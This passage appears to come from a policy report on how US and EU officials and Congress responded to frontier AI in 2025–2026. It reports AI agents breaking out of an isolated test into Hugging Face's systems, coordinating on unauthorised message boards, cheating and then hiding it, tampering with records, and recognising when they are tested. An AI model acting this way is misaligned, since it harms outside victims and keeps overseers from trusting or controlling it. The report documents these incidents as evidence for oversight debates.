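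| Super Intelligence Force, announced October 4 | A report to the president within 120 days | No. It makes recommendations. | Perhaps, through a study of "model control and accountability". |

With the June 2 order, Trump returned to voluntary testing before release, the approach in Biden's memorandum. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The public could not then tell whether the tests would look for the ability to automate AI research, or what the government would do if it found that ability.

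The Commerce Department's suspension of access to Anthropic's models was the only one of these measures that a company had to obey. If the ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own staff, it could have disrupted research at the company, since American AI laboratories employ many foreign scientists. But the ban only restricted who could use the models, so a team of American citizens could still have used them to build the next generation. The suspension shows that the executive branch can act against a frontier developer within days, so its other measures were voluntary at least partly by choice.

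Five senators complained that the administration's process was opaque. Secrecy may be justified when a model can help someone break into computer systems, because the details could help an attacker. Secrecy about the rules of a testing programme is harder to justify, because if developers and Congress do not know what the government is looking for, developers cannot prepare for the tests and Congress cannot judge whether voluntary testing is enough.

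Sacks and Trump sounded as if they still held their earlier views. In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In mid-September, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported.

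Two weeks later he signed an agreement with Amodei and five other executives. Over the summer, developers had disclosed cases in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, including the break-in at Hugging Face. These incidents seem to have influenced the White House more than any forecast did. Officials who doubted predictions about superintelligence could still want to stop AI agents from breaking into companies' servers.

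### The Accord

The Accord is one page long. Its signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft has its own superintelligence project.

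The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company promises to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) "during training and deployment"
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
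- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and see that the company fixes any problems

The Accord applies "during training", so a developer has to monitor a model while it is still being built, even if the public never gets to use it. A rule about product launches would not require this. However, the text asks companies to concentrate on "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not hack into systems. The word "like" allows a company to monitor how well its models do AI research, but the Accord does not require it. The Accord also does not commit companies to report results to the government or to slow down if the results are alarming.

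The auditor's job is also fairly limited. The companies agreed to let an outsider assess whether their controls work as intended, not how quickly AI is taking over the research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The six companies could therefore each pass a different audit. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed earlier that month would have been much better placed to see how research was changing.

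Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Accord itself has no penalties, though a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance might run some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, which was a concession from a White House that had spent 18 months warning about excessive regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

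Members of the administration's task force met the signatories two months later, on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they would put controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. No audit has yet been published under the Accord.

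### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He also said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

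The members of the Super Intelligence Force represent both sides of the administration's thinking. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that makes Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth members and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission one of three vice chairs. The outside participants include Sacks, who by then was no longer the president's AI adviser. The charter calls for a report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, and the possible downsides of excessive regulation.

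At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). AI systems that build their successors would fit most naturally under the third subject, but the advisers could also read it more narrowly, as a question about who pays when an AI agent causes damage.

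Clayton's remarks suggest the narrower reading. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was responding to events such as Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and said the Force was considering whether to make companies report incidents. According to the reported charter, these incidents would include security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass a system's safeguards.

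Mandatory reporting would go well beyond the Accord, and with it the government would have learned sooner about some of the summer's break-ins. It would do much less to track the automation of research. If a company hands more of its research to AI and nothing goes wrong, it has no incident to report, so the government could receive every report on time and still not know how much of the work people were doing.

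Democrats in Congress raised more basic objections. Representative Lori Trahan said that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to real protections or be a public relations exercise. Trahan's criticism is hard to answer, since a president can abolish a task force as easily as he created it. Gottheimer's question was still open in early December. By then the Force had met, ordered studies and set dates with the companies, but its recommendations were not due until about February 1, 2027.

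The Justice Department set up its own task force on November 5, the day METR published its study. The task force's job is to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. That job does not cover what developers do with their own models.

By November CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about their independence. Reporting to the White House might get test results to decision-makers faster. But the centre is one of the few places in the government that could check developers' claims for itself,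 and people would trust its findings less if they suspected the White House of shaping them.

### The word "superintelligence" and the missing reply

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition. In late November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, though a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The same report describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

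Nobody claims to have built superintelligence in researchers' sense of the word. If officials use nearly the same word for every AI system, they lose the usual name for what Pachocki and others are warning about. A company that told the government it was close to superintelligence would now have to explain which kind it meant.

The White House agreed that the technology was extraordinary, saying in its statement on the new term that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It said less about where this might lead. Trump came closest to addressing that at a rally in Arizona in mid-October, when he said that AI needed watching because it could become "too super", as Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»* reported. He did not mention AI systems that improve themselves.

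Sacks's August 2025 answer therefore remains the most direct response from a Trump official to the idea of recursive self-improvement. He gave it before OpenAI announced its targets and before METR studied Anthropic. The administration had more to respond to in the autumn of 2026. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that a few days before METR's study appeared, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Scripps News then reported METR's finding to a national audience in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

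When the task force met the companies on December 3, officials repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's account of the meeting contains no similar judgement about the speed of AI research. To make one, the government would need evidence from inside the companies, which neither the Accord nor the Force requires them to provide. The Force can recommend such a requirement in February, but the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers, would probably have to pass it into law.

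## Political leaders who repeated developer timelines, and the scientists who objected

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at the same Paris summit as Vance in February 2025 and took the developers' forecasts more seriously than he did. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). By May 20 she was presenting this forecast as the Commission's own. She told a conference in Brussels that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

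The wording changed from "some expect" in February to "we expect" three months later. The Commission enforces the AI Act against some of the companies whose executives make these forecasts, so people listen when its president agrees with them. Anyone who heard the second speech could reasonably have assumed that the Commission's experts had looked into the question in between.

### One sentence in a budget speech

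Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. She said the EU commits 90 percent of its budget in advance, and that the flexible part had been worth less than 4 percent. She gave AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody could plan for years ahead. She did not say what she meant by human reasoning, or where either date came from.

If officials had been wrong by more than two decades, that was a good reason not to fix spending seven years ahead, but also a reason to distrust the new date. Her proposal did not depend on that date, because the EU's next long-term budget starts in 2028, by which time her prediction for 2026 would have come true or failed. She could have made an equally good case for flexibility by saying that experts disagreed by decades.

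### What the Commission said it had relied on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission replied that it had drawn on its departments' professional knowledge and on the scientific literature. It named four experts: Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

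Three of the four run companies that benefit from high expectations of AI. Huang sells the chips that developers use to train frontier models, but he does not build such models.

The ICCL also noticed that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not disclosed this. A Commission spokesperson answered that staff used AI in their daily work but that "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link raises the possibility that somebody looked for evidence only after the ICCL asked for it, using a product made by one of the companies whose claims were in question, though it does not show that the forecast was wrong.

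### The letter and the reply

On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*). Within four days more than 200 academics had signed.

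The signatories also wanted the Commission to examine marketing claims about AI carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence. In the opening paragraphs, which peberanek (2025), in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, reproduces, they called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They gave three main reasons for objecting to von der Leyen's use of them:

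- It damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge.
- It fed a speculative bubble in AI investment.
- It made it harder for Commission staff to judge what AI companies told them, just as the Commission was starting to regulate those companies.

The third reason is the most specific to the Commission. An official who must question a company's account of its own model is in a difficult position if the president has already endorsed the company's view of where the technology is going.

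The letter's opening names Amodei, Huang and Altman as the basis for von der Leyen's statement. If L'Indipendente describes the Commission's reply correctly, the signatories left out Bengio, the one named expert who did not run a company, and so made the evidence look more one-sided than it was. But L'Indipendente does not say which of Bengio's statements the Commission used, and it matters a great deal whether he predicted human reasoning by 2026 or only warned that it might come soon.

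A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, adding that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That position is sensible and fits the purpose of the budget speech, but it is inconsistent with the sentence the scientists objected to, in which von der Leyen gave a single scenario and a year.

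The spokesperson could fairly have pointed out that von der Leyen had said "approach", not "reach", a difference that many people had dropped by then. A week after the speech, a columnist at the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie wrote that she had said AI would reach human levels of reasoning in 2026. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, went further and described her remark as being about superintelligence, which she had not mentioned.

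### Why it matters who repeats a forecast

A week later, two of the letter's signatories set out the objection at greater length in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). They argue that the developers' speculation had already entered European policy. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

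Much of the scientists' evidence about costs is less convincing. They cite the European Commission's in-house chatbot, which will cost about 7 million euros over three years, and the Commission's aim of tripling European data centre capacity within five to seven years. They also point out that data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These costs are real, but a government could want a chatbot and more data centres without believing that AGI was close.

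Their objection doesn't depend on those examples. Suppose a chief executive makes a forecast from data that only the company can see, and a head of government repeats it. An investor or a minister in another country then seems to have two sources, one of them public and apparently neutral, but nobody has checked the forecast since the executive made it. The company can even cite the government's agreement as support. This is harmful even if the executive was sincere and the forecast turns out to be right, because in the meantime people are more confident than the evidence allows.

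The Commission also had trouble with evidence that did not come from chief executives. On September 25, 2025, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 percent. Science|Business, a news service that covers research policy, found that the figure appeared to come from a paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper had been retracted that May after the university investigated it. A spokesperson did not deny that this was the source. No company had supplied the figure, so a rule against quoting executives would not have caught the mistake, and somebody needed to check the figure itself.

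Well before this, von der Leyen had proposed a global panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in a speech to the European Parliament, according to VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI*. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office, but the Commission was still recruiting them after the budget speech, as its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) shows.

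### Forecasts from people with nothing to sell

Some of those who expected powerful AI soon, including Bengio, had no company to promote. Bengio also signed a separate letter urging von der Leyen to use the AI Act's full powers over general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. His asking a regulator to act against the companies suggests that he was not helping them market their products.

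In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in Biden's White House, appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in an episode called *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein defined AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, and said that people in AI laboratories, outside researchers and former officials had been telling him it would arrive during Trump's term. He invited Buchanan partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI laboratory and had seen the subject from inside the government.

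According to an extract in the forum post *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Buchanan said that the Biden administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office, and that the next administration would have to deal with it as a matter of national security and economic strength. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (Lee, 2025) reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. This is a longer window than von der Leyen's single year.

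The interview is good evidence that the forecasts had persuaded a well-informed official with no product to sell, but weaker evidence that they were right. The government relies heavily on developers for information about unreleased models, so Buchanan's view may have rested partly on the same claims that the companies were making in public. Similar dates from laboratory staff, former officials and a journalist are weaker evidence if few of them reached those dates independently. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's predictions, agreed that AGI would be hugely important when it came, but objected that Klein had declared it imminent with too much certainty.

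Klein complained to Buchanan that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but that the conversation faltered when he asked what to do about it. Lee took up the same problem in his title.

### Planning without a date

A government that waits for scientists to agree about AGI is in effect assuming that it will not arrive soon, and nobody has checked that forecast either. This is the best defence of von der Leyen and Buchanan, and the scientists did not really answer it in their letter. But officials can prepare for AGI without adopting a developer's timeline. For example, Biden's October 2024 order to test frontier models for dangerous abilities made sense whether AGI was two or twenty years away.

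In January 2026 a British member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to make AGI safe. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the technology department that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, but that "the possibility of its development must be taken seriously". He gave no date. Unlike von der Leyen's statement, his answer contained nothing that scientists could have asked him to retract, but it also gives a department little idea of how quickly to prepare. A range of dates, with the reasons for it and the names of those who disagree, would be more useful than either statement.

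### The same dates for different causes

People who wanted very different things from governments used similar forecasts. Anthropic cited its forecast when asking the White House for stricter chip export controls and more electricity, while von der Leyen cited hers in asking for a flexible budget. On LessWrong, a forum where many members fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, the post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* called her sentence "remarkable" and took it as a sign that politicians could now discuss human-level AI openly. One reader there suggested, perhaps rightly, that she was not really trying to predict anything and had moved towards shorter timelines only because experts had.

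The reaction on LessWrong shows how a forecast can seem to gain support as it spreads. Readers who already thought AGI was near saw a senior politician agree with them. Six months later, the ICCL disclosed that she had relied largely on executives whose views those readers already knew.

Von der Leyen had already repeated, in September 2023, a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, which hundreds of AI developers and academics had signed that May. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents such warnings as a way for the industry to draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. On this view, both the promise and the fear of human-like AI help the companies by making their products sound extraordinarily powerful. That may explain why some executives talk this way, but it does not explain the warnings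 of Bengio or of Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who signed a petition in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Whether von der Leyen's statement has held up depends on which kind of reasoning she meant. Judging by Claude's coding work at Anthropic, it has held up well for solving difficult problems that somebody else has set, but by Anthropic's own account it has held up less well for deciding which goals are worth pursuing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed a good deal of reasoning to get in, but they showed poor judgement about what the testers would want.

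In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of claims about human-like AI, quotes their complaint that companies misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as measures of "general reasoning capacities". Their point was that a machine can prove difficult theorems without being able to reason well about everything else. More than 2,300 people have endorsed the declaration, according to Leiden University (2026). One of them, the physicist and former Dutch science minister Robbert Dijkgraaf, evidently thought the abilities were real, since he said that automated proofs were among the things transforming mathematics.

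The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen were too dismissive if they thought that nothing like her forecast could happen by 2026. But they were right that she had not shown why anyone should believe it. The Commission lacked evidence for the forecast in May 2025, and later progress does not change that. Her wording also made the forecast very hard to test, since a system can approach human reasoning for years without reaching it. If she had predicted in 2025 that AI would write most of the code at a leading developer within a year, the Commission could have checked by asking the developers for their figures. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that she said at the June 2026 summit that AI was developing exponentially.

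## What Congress asked in hearings and investigations

Congress can demand a company's records and make its executives testify under oath, but it rarely used these powers on AI developers between 2024 and 2026. Its members learned most of what they knew about automated AI research from letters to the companies, which could answer only in part, and from witnesses who had left the companies or never worked for them.

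### From AGI's arrival to the race with China

In July 2024, after press reports of problems at OpenAI, five senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety measures and how it treated its employees. They gave him until August 13 to reply, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*.

In September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, heard from people who had left OpenAI. The senators mainly wanted to know whether to take AGI seriously. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the leading companies did, and that some people inside them thought it could be only one to three years away. William Saunders, a former member of the technical staff, thought three years was plausible. The senators had no way to check these estimates. Saunders also said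 that nobody knew how to make sure such a system would be safe.

In June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Jack Clark of Anthropic, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Clark repeated his company's forecast that transformative AI would arrive around the end of 2026. Beall warned about losing control of superintelligent systems. But because the committee exists to study competition with China, it will tend to treat an early date as a reason to move faster, and at the hearing it mainly asked how the United States could stay ahead.

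Beall returned in April 2026 for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", held by a House Oversight subcommittee. Members asked about fake pornography, AI systems that might refuse military orders, and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, the AP reported. Several also worried about Anthropic's recent announcement that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that only selected customers could use it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

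Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Beall said the country could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded the members that voters expected Congress, not the companies, to protect them.

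Crane's question drew opinions. Nobody at the table could have settled it with evidence, and the answers did not require any company to act differently. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to set sensible rules and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

### The breach and the resignation

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from the internet. OpenAI said that most of the activity came from an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Internal deployment had been a fairly abstract concern for Congress until this incident, in which a model that the public could not use damaged another company.

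Congress reacted slowly to OpenAI's disclosure. About a week later, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the breach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing and asked a witness about the need for federal testing. CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* reports that Altman met senators in private on July 29 and told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his co-signatories asked OpenAI for its logs and called for a full investigation, including into possible negligence, in a letter published by his office (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

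By early September, Casar, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Lori Trahan had called for hearings, and 20 representatives had asked the Speaker to schedule some. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no committee was preparing one. A congressional aide told Irwin that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The House had about six weeks of session left in the year and the Senate about eight.

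On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Scripps News reported. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct". "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he added, as quoted by CNA.

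Neither man's reported remarks included new data on what AI systems could do or how much research they were doing. Coxon criticised how the companies behaved, which he was in a position to see. Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, since Hubinger was criticising his current employer. But Hubinger's statement is evidence of what some researchers sincerely believe, and legislators would need separate evidence that those researchers are right.

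The political effect was much larger than that of earlier warnings from staff. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that he, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, who led the Senate's Republican majority, were working together on legislation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Democrats still made most of the calls for new rules. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, joined them the same week, saying the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)).

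Geoffrey Hinton also briefed lawmakers privately that month. Private sessions like his and Altman's can inform those who attend, but they leave no public testimony to compare with later events.

### Hawley's 16 questions

Hawley, who now chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a six-page letter to Altman dated September 9. He asked 16 questions and wanted the answers, with documents, by October 1. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes several of them:

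- why OpenAI continued its tests after seeing evidence of "rogue AI activity"
- every occasion since the company's founding on which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system
- what OpenAI had done to stop its agents from obtaining personal information

Hawley's letter came a day after Coxon's resignation, but its origins were probably older. He relied heavily on a report that METR had published on August 26, after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reported that he also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said "just this week" that there was a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The breach had started the inquiry, and the week's warnings seem to have widened it. Hawley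 told Altman that he would examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" along with the hack, CyberScoop reported.

Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, which he called "reckless". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. METR's researchers mainly studied one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. His evidence showed why Congress needed OpenAI's records, but it did not prove his accusation.

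Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day. He cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was "even less auditable" than earlier ones (Blumenthal (2026)). He asked about earlier containment failures and OpenAI's limits on outside investigators, and set a deadline of September 24, according to TechSpot. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to the information they would need to judge the safety of OpenAI's models. In reply to Hawley and Van Hollen, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had already carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News.

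OpenAI had given Casar much the same answer. He had asked for its logs by August 24. The company responded a week late, on August 31, and referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation and the METR investigation. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and wrote that OpenAI had failed to release the logs. Mother Jones says that the company provided some of what he wanted, but even on that account, OpenAI chose which questions to answer. Casar could do little because, as a member of the minority party, he could not issue a subpoena.

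Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the company answered the 16 questions by October 1. If it did, Congress would learn a great deal about security failures but might learn much less about automated research. None of the questions that Mother Jones describes concerns how much of OpenAI's research was being done by AI systems or who was checking that work. OpenAI could answer all of those questions honestly without revealing how close it was to the automated researcher it had promised for March 2028.

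### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on September 30, the day after Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore questioned outsiders about what had happened inside OpenAI.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that about 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board. He said they found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of this larger effort. He also said that agents now worked so fast and in such numbers that people often could not supervise them in detail, and that companies were using AI systems to monitor other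 AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, spoke most directly about automated research. He said that AI systems already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train them to do the whole research process. He gave AI doing the whole process "about 50% chance by end of 2028" (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is nine months earlier, but by the time he testified the company had described that system as working under human supervision.

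Kokotajlo presented the number as a personal guess and did not explain in his spoken testimony how he had reached it. His testimony was still more useful to Congress than the forecasts of 2024 because he described what would change inside a company. He said that people are now like managers with AI employees. If AI does all the research, they would be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on.

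He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, to show that this was already beginning. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," Selsam wrote, adding that he struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Selsam is only one researcher, but his account fits what Painter said about supervision. Together they suggest that people could remain formally in charge of AI research while understanding less and less of it. A company could then truthfully say that humans still direct the work, but this would offer little reassurance.

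Kokotajlo gave three reasons to expect that misbehaviour will become harder to notice:

- Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- People are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.
- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to doctor the records of what they did.

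Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked about the chain of thought and how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. Companies could train other models to translate, but he thought this would be "very brittle". He also said the leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

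Gallego asked about an observable feature of existing models, so a researcher could answer from experience. Earlier sessions had lacked questions of this kind.

Hawley repeatedly raised the question of who should pay, and argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told him that state negligence law and consumer protection law might already apply to the breach. Ohm said criminal law was a worse fit because it usually requires proof that a human intended the act. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, for AI agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

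This would give companies a financial reason to keep their agents under control, and it fits the Hugging Face case well because there was a clear victim. It fits automated research less well, because a company that hands its research to AI may harm nobody for years, leaving no grounds to sue while it could still change course. If the harm that Hubinger and Kokotajlo fear did occur, no court could award damages afterwards.

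Kokotajlo asked for two things that would take effect earlier. He wanted much more transparency, and compared METR's visit to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it, and suggested 10 percent as an example.

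With a fixed amount of computing power, that would cut research computing by four fifths, but the companies keep adding more. A developer whose total grew fivefold could obey a 10 percent limit and still do as much research computing as before. The limit would slow research permanently only if Congress also capped total computing power or kept lowering the percentage. Kokotajlo offered a test that avoids this problem, which was whether the companies' measured progress towards automated research slows. Applying that test would require access to the measurements.

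Several senators worried that restraint would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and the Republican Joni Ernst did not expect China to pause. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Blumenthal attacked the Accord, saying that companies could stop being "morally bound". Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

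A lawsuit may uncover more of OpenAI's records than the senators did. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, asking the court to bar the company's agents from other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If a judge lets the case proceed, the group could seek internal documents before trial.

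### Who in Congress could examine the claims

Hawley's panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, ended up with the main investigation of a frontier developer because its chairman took an interest and no committee in Congress has AI as its main job. In September Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, meaning one set up for a particular subject. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat who had signed the 2024 letter to OpenAI, made a similar request on September 24.

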